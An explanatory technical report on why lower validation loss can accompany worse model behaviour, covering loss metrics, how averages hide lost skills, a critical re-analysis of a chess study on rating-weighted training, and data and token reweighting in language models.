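# When lower validation loss comes with worse model behaviour

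## What validation loss measures and why models are chosen by it

Validation loss is the average error a machine-learning model makes when it predicts data that its developers kept out of training. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it to choose training data, model designs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). A model with a lower validation loss is usually better at what people want from it, but researchers have documented changes that lowered the loss and made the model worse at playing chess or solving mathematics problems.

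### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The same kind of model can predict sequences other than language, such as the moves in a chess game written as a list.

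The measure of error is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth costs 4.61. The loss on a text of T tokens is the average of these costs:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower this average on a very large body of text. At every position the model receives the true preceding tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter, calls this practice by its usual name, teacher forcing. The loss therefore measures how well the model predicts the next token when the preceding tokens are correct, whereas a model in use has to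 continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

A model can lower its training loss by memorising the training text, so developers also measure the loss on text they have held out. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, distinguish a development set (also called a validation set), which developers check repeatedly as they work, from a test set, which they use once or a very few times at the end. Developers who use the test set repeatedly begin to tune their model to its quirks without meaning to. Jurafsky and Martin add that held-out text should resemble the text the model is for, so someone building a speech recogniser for chemistry lectures should test it on chemistry lectures.

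A general-purpose model has no single use, and its validation set is a mixture of different kinds of text. The small validation set for OLMo 3, an open language model, contains 18,523 documents, according to *Byte Language Models* (2026). Its sources include web crawls, books, scientific papers, Reddit, program code and Wikipedia. Whoever chose that mixture also decided how much each kind of text counts in the average.

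### Perplexity and bits per byte

Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, instead of the loss. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a language of three words, red, green and blue, and the test text "red red red red blue". Model A gives each word a probability of one third, so its loss is ln 3, or 1.10, and its perplexity is 3, the number of equally likely words at each step. Model B gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. It gives the whole text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.041, for a loss of 0.64 and a perplexity of 1.89. B predicts the text better overall, but the average loss doesn't show that it predicts blue much worse, with a probability of 0.1 compared with A's one third.

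Perplexity is higher on real text. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on held-out articles. The model that used only word frequencies had a perplexity of 962. Using the previous word as well lowered it to 170, and using the previous two words lowered it to 109.

Perplexity ranks models exactly as the loss does, but it stretches the differences, and both depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Short tokens are easier to predict than long ones, and there are more of them. The usual correction is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters:

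bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × L / ln 2

*Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) compares two tokenizers and shows how much the choice of metric can matter. The new tokenizer cut validation perplexity by 13%, from 312.78 to 271.47, but it cut bits per character, a measure similar to bits per byte, by only 1%. Most of the gap arises because perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, which fell by only about 2.5%. The rest arises because the new tokenizer splits the same text into slightly more tokens.

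Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, although many papers describe it as independent. They considered untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so they should all score the same. But a larger vocabulary raises the number of bits per token and lowers the number of tokens per byte, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens; the best size was 504 on Hindi and about 117,000 on Russian. Bits per byte correctly measures how compactly a tokenizer and a model together encode a text, but it does not isolate the model's contribution. The problem disappears when two runs use the same tokenizer and validation text, and loss, perplexity and bits per byte then all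 rank the runs in the same order.

### Why developers select by loss

A downstream task is the use or test a model is meant for, such as translating, playing a game or answering examination questions. Jurafsky and Martin say that running the model on its real task is the only way to know whether an improvement helps there. They explain that people often use perplexity instead because running whole systems is expensive and perplexity usually correlates with task results. Measuring validation loss only takes running the model once over a fixed text, with no answers to generate or grade.

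Validation loss can also show improvement before test scores do. A small model may score no better than chance on a hard mathematics test while its loss falls steadily, so developers can compare training recipes by their loss on small models and use the best one to train a large model. Scaling laws, formulas that predict the result of a large training run from a series of small ones, have traditionally predicted loss for the same reason.

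Task scores are much harder to work with. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores fluctuate within a single training run. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion parameters, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, varied by 1.7 percentage points. Two training recipes can easily differ by less than that. The paper then divided the spread of scores among 25 models, each trained on different data, by the fluctuation within a run. For exact answers on the mathematics benchmark Minerva MATH, the ratio was 1.9, so the gap between the best and worst models was only about twice the fluctuation within a single run. Small models' scores on that benchmark correctly predicted which of two larger models would do better 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

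When Heineman and colleagues scored the same benchmark by bits per byte on the correct answers, the ratio rose to 88.6. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, whereas cross-entropy changes with every small shift in probability. The result supports using cross-entropy as a smooth measure. But because it used task loss, which is cross-entropy measured only on the correct answers of a downstream task, it does not show that average loss over a general validation set tracks task performance equally well.

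In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) argue that the unreliability of task scores has been overstated. In 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, they found that accuracy Q follows a simple law in the training budget C, −ln Q = A/C^α, where A and α are constants for each benchmark. Predictions for budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those used in the fit were off by two percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. That is accurate enough to plan a large run, but too coarse for choosing between two recipes at the same budget whose scores differ by a point.

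Developers often have good reason to fall back on validation loss. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), task results from runs of different sizes and training strategies fell on a single curve when plotted against validation bits per byte. But loss and benchmark accuracy can rank models differently. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of training a small model, using validation loss as the main measure because the benchmark scores were noisy. The model with the lowest loss, 3.792, came second in average accuracy with 42.9%, while the most accurate, at 43.3%, had a loss of 3.870. The paper attributes the disagreement to noise, which may well be right, but scores this noisy can't be used to tell a chance reversal from a real one.

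### How an average can hide a lost skill

Strings that occur often can dominate both perplexity and bits per byte, as *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well language models fit text, acknowledges. Suppose model B predicts routine prose a little better than model A but predicts worked mathematics much worse. If the validation set is mostly prose, B can still have the lower loss.

| | Model A | Model B |
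|---|---|---|
| Loss on prose | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Loss on mathematics | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| Average with 30% prose, 70% mathematics | 1.85 | 2.24 |
| Average with 99.5% prose, 0.5% mathematics | 1.50 | 1.41 |

A developer would keep A on the first mixture and B on the second, even though the models are the same in both rows. In the second mixture, B's improvement in prose lowers the average loss by about 0.1, while its worse performance in mathematics raises it by 0.003.

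The damage is considerable for anyone who wants to use the model for mathematics. A rise of 0.60 in the loss means that the typical probability of the correct token falls from 13.5% to 7.4%. At that rate, a correct solution of ten tokens becomes about 400 times less likely, because the drop compounds with each token.

If B's loss is lower by g on one group and higher by h on the other, B has the lower average loss whenever the second group's share is below g/(g + h). Here the threshold is 0.10/0.70, or one seventh. A developer who reports the loss separately for each group will see the problem, but only if someone thought to separate those groups beforehand.

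Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question into parts. One part measures how likely the model is to respond with any of the listed options, and another measures how likely it is to pick the right one among them. Where several wordings count as the same answer, a third part covers the particular wording. Accuracy depends only on the choice among the options. Across 49 trained models with different tokenizers, most of the difference in bits per byte came from the first part, in all sixteen combinations of benchmark, scoring method and set of models. A model can therefore lower its loss by learning to respond with a listed option, without getting better at picking the right one. The proportions may differ when models vary in training data or design instead of tokenizer, but the loss can be split this way for any model.

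### Three ways loss and behaviour come apart

In the mildest case, two models behave differently but have equal loss, so the loss favours neither the better model nor the worse one. This happens in the example above when mathematics makes up exactly one seventh of the validation set, because both models then average 1.57. It can also happen on a single prediction. Suppose two chess models both give the correct move a probability of 0.40, so both have a loss of 0.92 on that move. The first gives its most likely wrong move a probability of 0.35, and the second gives its most likely wrong move 0.45. If each plays its most probable move, the first plays correctly and the second blunders.

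Validation loss is misleading when the model with the lower loss performs worse as soon as it is used. Model B on the prose-heavy mixture is one example. Another is a real chess model whose validation loss improved but whose play weakened when its developer weighted the training games by the players' ratings. Testing the models on the task itself would reveal the problem immediately.

Testing a pretrained model may not help when the harm appears only after further training. Most language models are later fine-tuned, which means they are trained on narrower data for a particular purpose. A model can have lower loss than another after pretraining, and even do better on tests, yet perform worse once both have had the same fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) report such cases in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They also point out that one team often picks the "best"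 pretrained model and another adapts it later. The team that picks the model may therefore never see how it performs after fine-tuning.

In ordinary overfitting, the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise. Chen and colleagues showed this clearly by training a model of 150 million parameters for 100 passes over the same 75 million tokens of web text. The validation loss reached its lowest point, 4.015, on the 16th pass and then rose until training stopped, because the model was memorising the text. A developer can see that rise and apply the standard remedy, which is to keep the checkpoint from the 16th pass. This report covers a different problem, in which the validation loss falls while the model's behaviour gets worse, so a developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss ends up with the worse model.

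## A chess model trained with games weighted by player rating

The clearest reported case of lower validation loss alongside worse behaviour comes from chess. In *Tracking vs. Deciding*, Li and Jiang (2026) trained models to play like strong humans, mistakes included, and to pick each move without searching through possible replies. When they gave strong players' games more weight in training, the models played better. When they increased this weighting much further, the validation loss fell from 1.48 to about 1.40 and the play got worse. Li and Jiang attribute the worse play to a loss of state tracking, the ability to work out the board from the moves so far. They give little evidence that the play got worse, and even less for this explanation.

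### What the model has to learn

Li and Jiang's models predict the next move from the list of moves so far and a player rating to imitate, whereas many chess programs take the current position as input. To predict the thirtieth move, a model has to infer where the pieces are from the first 29, then find a good move from that position. If it infers the wrong square for an enemy bishop, it may choose a move that would be excellent with the bishop there but loses the queen in the actual game.

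Li and Jiang measure tracking mainly by how often the model's move is illegal in the real position. They measure decision quality by matches and by Top-1 accuracy, which is how often the model's most probable move is the one the human played. These measures overlap because a model that has tracked the board incorrectly will often miss the human's move. The illegal-move rate can also miss small tracking errors, since a model with a slightly wrong board can still make a legal move.

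When Li and Jiang cut the early moves from the input and kept only the most recent ones, a small model's illegal-move rate rose from 1.06% to 2.60%. They also looked at positions that had occurred before in the same game, where a player can repeat moves and accept a draw. When they removed the repeated moves from the input but kept the position the same, the model sometimes changed its choice between repeating and playing on. A transformer (the standard design for language models) that received the board position as text lost eight of ten games to the move-list model and drew the other two.

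### Removing weak players' games

Chess ratings, usually called Elo ratings, predict results from the difference between two players. A player who is d points ahead should score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

To imitate highly rated players, Li and Jiang trained a model of 28 million parameters only on those players' games, and the illegal-move rate rose from 1.06% to 1.82%. They attribute the increase to strong players' games covering too few kinds of position. Weak players put pieces on unusual squares and get into situations that a master would avoid, so a model that has to predict their games learns to track pieces across a wider range of positions.

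This problem showed up in validation loss. On the original model's validation set, the filtered model's loss was 2.01, compared with 1.75 for the original, so its perplexity was about 7.5 instead of 5.8. Part of that increase probably has nothing to do with tracking the board, because a model that has never seen weak players will predict their moves badly even if it tracks the board perfectly. Still, a developer choosing by loss would have rightly kept the original.

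Fine-tuning on strong players' games also failed at this size. Li and Jiang made five attempts, using fast online games between highly rated players, mixtures of these, and over-the-board tournament games, and each produced a weaker model than the original. But a model with 120 million parameters gained roughly 50 to 100 rating points from fine-tuning on 60,000 games by the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. The larger model may have had spare capacity, or one player's games may be more coherent training data than a mixture of many players' games. Li and Jiang changed both the model size and the source of the games, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

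### Weighting the games instead

Their next idea was to keep every game and change how much each one counted. In its general form the weighted loss is

L_w = Σ w(e_i) ℓ_i / Σ w(e_i)

where ℓ_i is the cross-entropy on one move and w(e_i) is the weight for the rating e_i attached to it. Uniform weighting counts all games equally. Linear weighting rises in a straight line with rating until the strongest games count 20 times as much as the weakest. Exponential weighting multiplies the weight by a fixed factor for every step up in rating and ends at 200 to 1. It is also much harsher on average players. In the plain form of each scheme, a game halfway up the rating scale has about half the weight of a top game under linear weighting and one fourteenth under exponential weighting.

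A group of games influences training according to its gradient share, the fraction of the total training signal that comes from that group. This share depends on both the number of games in the group and their weight. The table gives the share of low-rated games in a simplified case with only two groups, one at each end of the rating scale, where every game would produce an equally strong signal if unweighted.

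| Weighting | Share of low-rated games, equal numbers | Share of low-rated games, ten for each high-rated game |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 91% |
| 20:1 | 4.8% | 33% |
| 200:1 | 0.5% | 4.8% |

Li and Jiang say low-rated games contribute about 0.5% of the gradient under exponential weighting. They call this "functionally zero", so they think the scheme brought back the filtering problem. The figure matches the middle column. If there were ten weak games for every strong one, 200:1 weighting would leave the weak games the same share as 20:1 weighting does when the numbers are equal. Li and Jiang found that 20:1 worked well, so whether a ratio is too steep depends on the mix of players in the data.

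Other chess researchers have evened out the mix of player ratings. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a move-list model called Allie on 91 million games from the website Lichess. Because weaker players dominated the raw data, the researchers sampled roughly equal numbers of games from each band of 100 rating points. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, also resampled Lichess games so that all skill levels counted equally. Balancing gives rare strong games more influence without pushing the weight of weak games towards zero, so it is a natural scheme to test against the other three.

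### Model size and moderate weighting

Li and Jiang trained four models to separate the effect of size from that of weighting.

| Model | Parameters | Weighting | Illegal moves | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small uniform | 28 million | 1:1 | 1.06% | 46.5% |
| Small linear | 28 million | 20:1 | 1.13% | 47.0% |
| Large uniform | 120 million | 1:1 | 0.22% | 50.85% |
| Large linear | 120 million | 20:1 | 0.26% | 51.2% |

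Li and Jiang conclude that increasing model size improves tracking, while weighting improves decisions but slightly worsens tracking. Increasing size clearly did cut illegal moves, to about a fifth. But it also raised Top-1 accuracy by more than four points, while weighting raised it by half a point or less. They attribute most of the gain from size to better tracking. That may be right, but it means that Top-1 accuracy doesn't measure decisions separately from tracking.

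Weighting makes the model only very slightly worse at tracking the board. Distinguishing an illegal-move rate of 0.22% from one of 0.26% by two standard errors takes about 120,000 test moves from each model. The rate increases at both model sizes, though, and the board probes provide weak supporting evidence. A probe is a simple classifier that reads information out of a model's internal activations, in this case the contents of each square. Probe accuracy was 93.4% on the small uniform model, 93.1% on the small linear model and 98.0% on the large linear model. If those are averages over all 64 squares, the probes got about four squares wrong per board on the small models and about one on the large model. Li and Jiang did not probe the large uniform model, so there is no probe-based estimate of weighting's effect at the larger size.

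The models also played each other. The last column converts each score into a rating gap with the formula above.

| Match | Wins, losses, draws | Score | Implied rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small linear v small uniform | 40, 23, 37 | 58.5% | 60 |
| Large uniform v small uniform | 80, 54, 66 | 56.5% | 45 |
| Large linear v large uniform | 41, 24, 35 | 58.5% | 60 |
| Large linear v small uniform | 66, 8, 26 | 79.0% | 230 |
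| Large linear v small linear | 66, 12, 22 | 77.0% | 210 |

Moderate weighting won at both sizes, but the wins were barely statistically significant. Li and Jiang report p-values between 0.03 and 0.05 for the first three matches, and none of these results would remain significant after correcting for five tests.

They also call the combination of size and weighting superadditive, meaning that the two together gave more than the sum of their separate effects. The large uniform model was 45 points above the small uniform one, and the large linear model was 60 above the large uniform one. On a single rating scale, that should put the large linear model 105 points above the small uniform one, but it won their direct match by 230, a discrepancy of about 2.6 standard errors. Weighting was also worth 60 points at both sizes, so those two matches show no superadditivity. Some players have styles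 that trouble particular opponents, and models may too, but matches of 100 games are too short to tell that from luck.

The large linear model still played well, reaching a rating of 2570 on Lichess over 253 games of bullet chess, in which each side has only a minute or two for the whole game. The small uniform model reached about 2000. That gap predicts that the large model would score 96% against the small one, but it scored 79% in their direct match, so results against people and between models aren't interchangeable here either.

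The large linear model was also good at imitating people. On 12,000 positions from bullet games between strong players, it predicted the human's move 55.2% of the time. Two versions of the model described in *Maia-2* (2024), which use only the current position, scored 50.0% and 50.4%. Li and Jiang point out that their model had more information, since the moves show how a position arose, and its lead was widest in the opening. Allie, which also uses the moves and has three times as many parameters, scored 55.7% on a different test, and Monroe and colleagues later reached 57.1% on that test with a 79-million-parameter model. The large linear model was also much more likely to blunder where the human had, doing so in 49.2% of those positions and 6.6% of the others.

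### The over-weighted model

For their most heavily weighted model, Li and Jiang kept the size at 120 million parameters, switched to exponential weighting at 200:1, and trained on 100 million games, up from 50 million for the large linear model.

The new model did better on every reported offline measure. Its validation loss was about 1.40, against 1.48 for the large linear model. It made no illegal moves, and it was better at predicting the moves of highly rated players. But Li and Jiang describe it as the worst player of their 120-million-parameter models, below even the one with uniform weights. They say its endgame play collapsed and it lost to the large linear model.

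The paper gives no score or number of games for the central finding, that the model with the lower loss plays worse. It lists a Lichess rating for the large linear model but describes the over-weighted model's play only as "weaker". Its table of matches gives wins, losses and draws for every other comparison but omits the over-weighted model.

Only one numerical result counts against the over-weighted model, and it concerns rating control. The models take a rating as input, so a model can play itself with one side set to 2600 and the other to 1200. The 2600 side of the large linear model won 27 to 13. With the over-weighted model the result was 17 to 16, and Li and Jiang conclude that the rating control had broken.

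A score of 27 to 13 corresponds to a gap of about 127 rating points, but the settings were 1,400 points apart, so the control barely worked even in the model with that score. The control may well have broken in the model that scored 17 to 16, but 73 games are too few to show it. If both models had the same underlying success rate, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five.

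The weighting itself is also likely to weaken the model's ability to match its play to a given rating. If games by 1200-rated players contribute almost nothing to training, the model hardly learns to play differently when given a rating of 1200. This would happen even if it tracked the position of every piece perfectly.

### The bottleneck explanation

Li and Jiang's own explanation starts from a bound on performance:

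P ≤ min(T, Q)

P is playing strength, T is how well the model tracks the board, and Q is the quality of its decisions. The weaker of T and Q limits P. A model will play poorly if it always knows the board but has poor judgement, or if it has good judgement but keeps getting the positions of the pieces wrong.

From this they derive a best weighting. Let r be the ratio between the highest and lowest weight. They assume that steeper weighting harms tracking and helps decisions, each in proportion to the logarithm of r:

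T(r) = T₀ − α ln r

Q(r) = Q₀ + β ln r

T₀ and Q₀ are the values under uniform weighting, and α and β say how sensitive each ability is. Li and Jiang take T₀ to be the larger, on the grounds that their unweighted models tracked well enough and decided badly. Raising r then lifts the weaker ability until the two lines cross. Beyond the crossing tracking is the weaker one, and performance falls. Setting T(r) equal to Q(r) gives

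r* = exp((T₀ − Q₀) / (α + β))

With invented values of T₀ = 80, Q₀ = 50 and α = β = 5, the best ratio is e³, or about 20, where tracking and decision quality are both 65. At a ratio of 200, decision quality rises to 76 but tracking falls to 54, so performance is 54, only slightly better than the 50 under uniform weighting. Li and Jiang expect a larger model to have a higher T₀ and a smaller α. Changing these to 90 and 4 raises the best ratio to about 85, so a larger model should tolerate steeper weighting.

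The picture is plausible, but the derivation is weak. It treats an upper limit on performance as the performance itself, but the limit doesn't show where performance peaks unless the model reaches it. Li and Jiang also have no common scale for T and Q. An illegal-move rate of 0.26% can't be compared with an accuracy of 51.2%, so their diagnosis that the large linear model sits where T ≈ Q only means that it played well. The curve has four unknown constants, but they tried only three ratios, the last with a different shape of weighting and twice the data. They acknowledge in their limitations that three ratios and two model sizes don't determine the form of the curve, but they don't mention the doubled data there.

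### Did the model lose track of the board?

Li and Jiang say that tracking became the bottleneck again in the over-weighted model. But their main measure of tracking improved, with illegal moves falling from 0.26% to none, and the model's accuracy on strong players' moves also improved. By their own measures, both T and Q rose, so the limit on performance should have risen too. A model that falls short of this limit doesn't refute it, but the limit doesn't explain the shortfall.

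The explanation could still be right if making legal moves is a poor test of whether a model tracks the board, and there is good reason to think it is. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained chess models on several large sets of games and found that 99.75% to 99.98% of their moves were legal in ordinary tests. They then had an opponent choose legal moves to provoke an illegal reply. Against a model trained on human games, the opponent succeeded 67% of the time after an opening of 20 random moves and 86% of the time after 60. A model trained almost entirely on strong players' games could therefore make no illegal moves in familiar positions and still lose track of the board in strange ones.

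That makes the claim possible but is not evidence for it. Li and Jiang report no board probe for the over-weighted model, where one was most needed. A probe would still have left doubt, because Balogh and Jelasity found that the information a probe could recover from their models had little to do with which moves the models made.

The difference in data is harder to interpret because the extra 50 million games may have changed the mix of players or the number of times the model trained on each game. Either change could affect play regardless of how the games were weighted. More games should otherwise help, if anything, so the extra games don't obviously account for the weaker play.

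A different explanation would fit the collapsed endgames at least as well. Strong players often resign lost positions, so their games may contain relatively few won endgames played out to checkmate. A model trained almost entirely on those games could track every piece and make legal moves but still lose won games, because it had few examples of how to finish them. This explanation is a guess, but Li and Jiang's results don't favour their account over it.

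A chess model's accuracy at predicting human moves can be a poor measure of how well it plays endgames. Allie's accuracy rose as games went on and was highest near the end, but in a trial with more than 2,400 human players, many complained about its late-game blunders. Endgames contain many easily predicted moves, so average accuracy can be high even when the model makes a few serious blunders.

### Do 1.48 and 1.40 measure the same thing?

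Validation losses can rank two models only if they are computed on the same data, weighted the same way. Li and Jiang don't say whether theirs were. They explain the result by writing that validation loss is "dominated by high-weighted positions where predictions are most confident", which sounds like they averaged it using the training weights. If so, they scored one model with 20:1 weights and the other with 200:1 weights, and the second model's loss could be lower even if the two models' predictions were equally good.

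Strong players do seem easier for these models to predict. The large linear model matched 54.3% of moves by players rated 2100 to 2300 and 56.8% of moves by players above 2700. *Maia-2* reports perplexities that give a rough idea of how much this could change the loss. Its model had a perplexity of 4.30 for players rated up to 1600, which is a loss of 1.46. The loss was 1.36 for players between 1600 and 2000 and 1.39 for those above 2000. The largest difference between these groups, 0.10, is slightly more than the 0.08 difference that Li and Jiang have to explain.

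Still, changing the weights would explain the whole fall in validation loss from 1.48 to 1.40 only if it shifted nearly all the weight from one group of games to the other. In the example with ten weak games for each strong one, going from 20:1 to 200:1 reduces the weak games' share of the weight from 33% to 4.8%. With a difference in loss of 0.10 between the groups, the average falls by about 0.03. Li and Jiang's data may cover a wider range of ratings, with larger differences. The average could also rise, since an older model in the same comparison, trained on players rated about 1900, had a higher loss on the strongest players than on the weakest. Weighting probably explains some of the fall if the validation weights changed, and perhaps all of it if the validation games changed too.

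Even if the numbers are comparable, the fall could easily hide serious damage, as in the prose and mathematics example in the previous section. If a model's loss improves by 0.11 on 99% of positions and worsens by 3.0 on the remaining 1%, the average falls by 0.08. A rise of 3.0 means the model gives the human's move one twentieth of its former probability. If these positions occur at random, a player who makes 40 moves in a game has a one in three chance of meeting at least one. Li and Jiang give this as the general reason that lower loss can come with worse play, since one blunder can lose a game however well the model predicts the routine moves. The reasoning is sound, and it applies equally to a model that loses track of the position and to one with bad endgame technique.

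### Checkpoints and sampling temperature

A separate experiment by Li and Jiang involves how a program turns probabilities into moves. Temperature controls how strongly the program prefers the most likely moves. At temperature τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two moves have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the program picks the second move 60% as often as the first at temperature 1, and 0.6% as often at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0, it always plays the first.

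Li and Jiang took an earlier and a later checkpoint from one training run and had them play 100 games at each of four temperatures.

| Temperature | Earlier checkpoint wins | Draws | Later checkpoint wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 23 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 39 | 18 | 43 |

They conclude that the better checkpoint depends on the temperature. In their account, the extra training mostly improved the improbable moves and had less effect on the most probable one, so it helps only when the program sometimes plays improbable moves.

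We can learn almost nothing from the result at temperature 0, because two players who never vary their choices repeat the same game whenever they start from the same position with the same colours. If all 100 games began from the normal starting position, there were only two different games, each played 50 times, and each checkpoint won one of them. Among the other results, only the earlier checkpoint's win at 0.1 is statistically clear (p ≈ 0.02). The change between 0.1 and 0.3 is borderline (p ≈ 0.04).

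The general claim that playing strength depends on temperature is better supported. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300, and at a temperature close to 0 these models played at about 1500. They attribute this to the model averaging over many players who make different mistakes, so that choosing its most probable move works like a majority vote. At higher temperatures the models lost this advantage. Validation loss is normally computed from the probabilities before any temperature adjustment, so a model with a single validation loss can play at quite different strengths depending on the temperature. A training change that improves only the probabilities of unlikely moves lowers the loss but may not improve the play of a program that never chooses those moves.

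### Where games break down

Li and Jiang also looked for a "degeneration point" in each game, which they define as the first lasting rise in the rate of blunders. They had models play themselves 1,000 times, counted every move that lost the equivalent of more than five pawns as a blunder, and smoothed the blunder rate over a sliding window of moves. They found a degeneration point in 63.2% of a baseline model's games, at a median of move 26, and in 19.5% of the large linear model's games, at a median of move 31.

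Li and Jiang lined up all the games at this point and found that the blunder rate was low before it, jumped sharply, and then stayed high. They call this a cliff. They think one tracking error leads to a stranger position, which makes the next error more likely (a form of the compounding errors long known in robotics).

Some of the cliff comes from the method. Lining games up at the moment when blunders become frequent in each one makes the average jump there, even if the blunders are clustered by luck. This selection also affects the very small p-values that Li and Jiang report for the difference between before and after. Repeating the analysis on simulated games, with a blunder rate that rises smoothly and no compounding, would show how large a cliff the method produces on its own. The drop from 63.2% to 19.5% is more informative because both figures come from the same method.

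To explain why breakdowns come late, they offer a formula based on how thinly the training games cover the possible positions. If the number of distinct positions grows as b^t after t steps, then N training games provide about N/b^t examples of each. Tracking becomes unreliable when this falls below some threshold k, which happens at

t* = log(N/k) / log b

With 50 million games, b = 2 and a threshold of one game, t* is 25.6. Li and Jiang present it as a rough guide to when failures become likely. They acknowledge that b changes during a game and that complicated positions need more examples than simple ones.

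Taken at face value, the formula makes the over-weighted model harder to explain. Its 100 million games should have delayed the horizon by one step. Heavy weighting means many of those games hardly count, but even if nine tenths of them had no effect, the horizon would come only 3.3 steps sooner. The change would be larger with a smaller b. But because the formula is logarithmic, the horizon changes slowly with the amount of data, whereas Li and Jiang report a collapse.

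### An experiment that could settle it

The missing comparison is between 120-million-parameter models trained on the same 50 million games for the same number of steps, with weights of 1:1, 20:1 and 200:1, and with each run repeated from several random starting points. One extra run with linear weights at 200:1 would separate the effect of the weighting's steepness from the effect of its shape.

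Every model's validation loss should then be measured on the same unweighted games, with separate figures for each rating band and each phase of the game. The reversal is real if the 200:1 model has the lower loss on these games and still plays worse. If it has the higher loss, then validation loss did reflect the harm, as in the filtering experiment, and the figure of 1.40 came from changing the data or the weights.

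Measuring playing strength requires longer matches from varied openings. Over 100 games, the rating gap between the large linear and large uniform models has a standard error of about 28 points. Over 2,000 games, the number Monroe and colleagues played to compare versions of a full chess engine, the error would be about 6 points.

Testing whether a model tracks the board requires games unlike those it was trained on. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) provides 10,000 games of random legal moves, cut to the lengths of human games, with the exact board after every move. Walker and Lyons trained several kinds of model to report the board. Scores on human games stopped distinguishing the designs at about 18 million parameters, while scores on random games still distinguished them at 43 million. Random games also exposed a failure in Allie, whose most probable move was always legal in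 human games but was illegal 3.4% of the time in random games when the king was in check.

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) describes a method that would help separate board tracking from judgement about moves. In a notation that records each move as a starting square and a destination, one can supply the starting square and check whether the model completes the move legally. This tests whether the model has tracked which piece is on that square and where it can go, without requiring it to choose which piece to move.

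The most direct test would use pairs of games that reach the same position by different routes, one common and one unusual. The best move is the same in both, so any difference in play must come from how the model handles the history. If the 200:1 model plays well after the common route but blunders after the unusual one, and the 20:1 model plays well after both, Li and Jiang are right about tracking. If the 200:1 model mishandles the same endgames after either route but passes the random-game tests, it tracks the pieces correctly but hasn't learned how to play those endgames.

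## Reweighting data and tokens in language models

Li and Jiang weighted chess games by the players' ratings. Developers of language models weight their training data by deciding what share comes from each source, such as web pages or mathematics. Some also give each token its own weight in the loss. Changing the shares has sometimes lowered both validation loss and test scores. Weighting tokens has greatly raised test scores while very probably making the ordinary validation loss worse.

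### How weights change what a model learns

A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the next token in the training text has weight w and the model gave it probability p. The update raises that token's logit in proportion to w(1 − p) and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to w times the other token's probability. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that a weight of zero or more can strengthen or weaken this update but can't reverse it.

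Weighting a source scales the updates from all its tokens. Sampling the source more often has the same average effect, but it repeats texts if the source is small.

Weights can also change which predictions are best. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, show that if the weights stay fixed during training, the best probability for each token v in a given context is

q(v) ∝ w(v) × f(v)

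where f(v) is how often v follows that context in the data. Say token A follows 60% of the time and token B 40%. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.67, when the model predicts exactly 60% and 40%. With weights of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, the best predictions become 82% and 18%, and the ordinary loss of a model that makes them is 0.80. The weighted objective and the unweighted validation loss therefore disagree even after perfect training. A program that always picks the most probable token would behave the same with either model, whereas one that samples would pick B less than half as often with the second.

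Weights on whole sources have this effect only when the context doesn't reveal the source. If the context is obviously Python code, every possible next token has the same weight, which cancels out of the formula. The weights still matter in practice because a model with limited size and training can't fit everything, and the weights influence which errors it reduces most. This also applies to the chess models, which received the player's rating as an input.

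### Choosing a data mixture by validation loss

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, set out to find the mixture of fine-tuning data with the lowest validation loss. They modelled the loss on source i as

L_i = C_i (N_i + k_i M_i^α_i)^(−β_i) + E_i

where N_i is the number of training tokens from that source and M_i the number from all the others. The term k_i M_i^α_i converts the other sources' tokens into an equivalent amount of data from source i. C_i and β_i set how fast the loss falls with more data, and E_i is the level it can't fall below. An optimiser then chooses the shares that minimise the sum of these losses.

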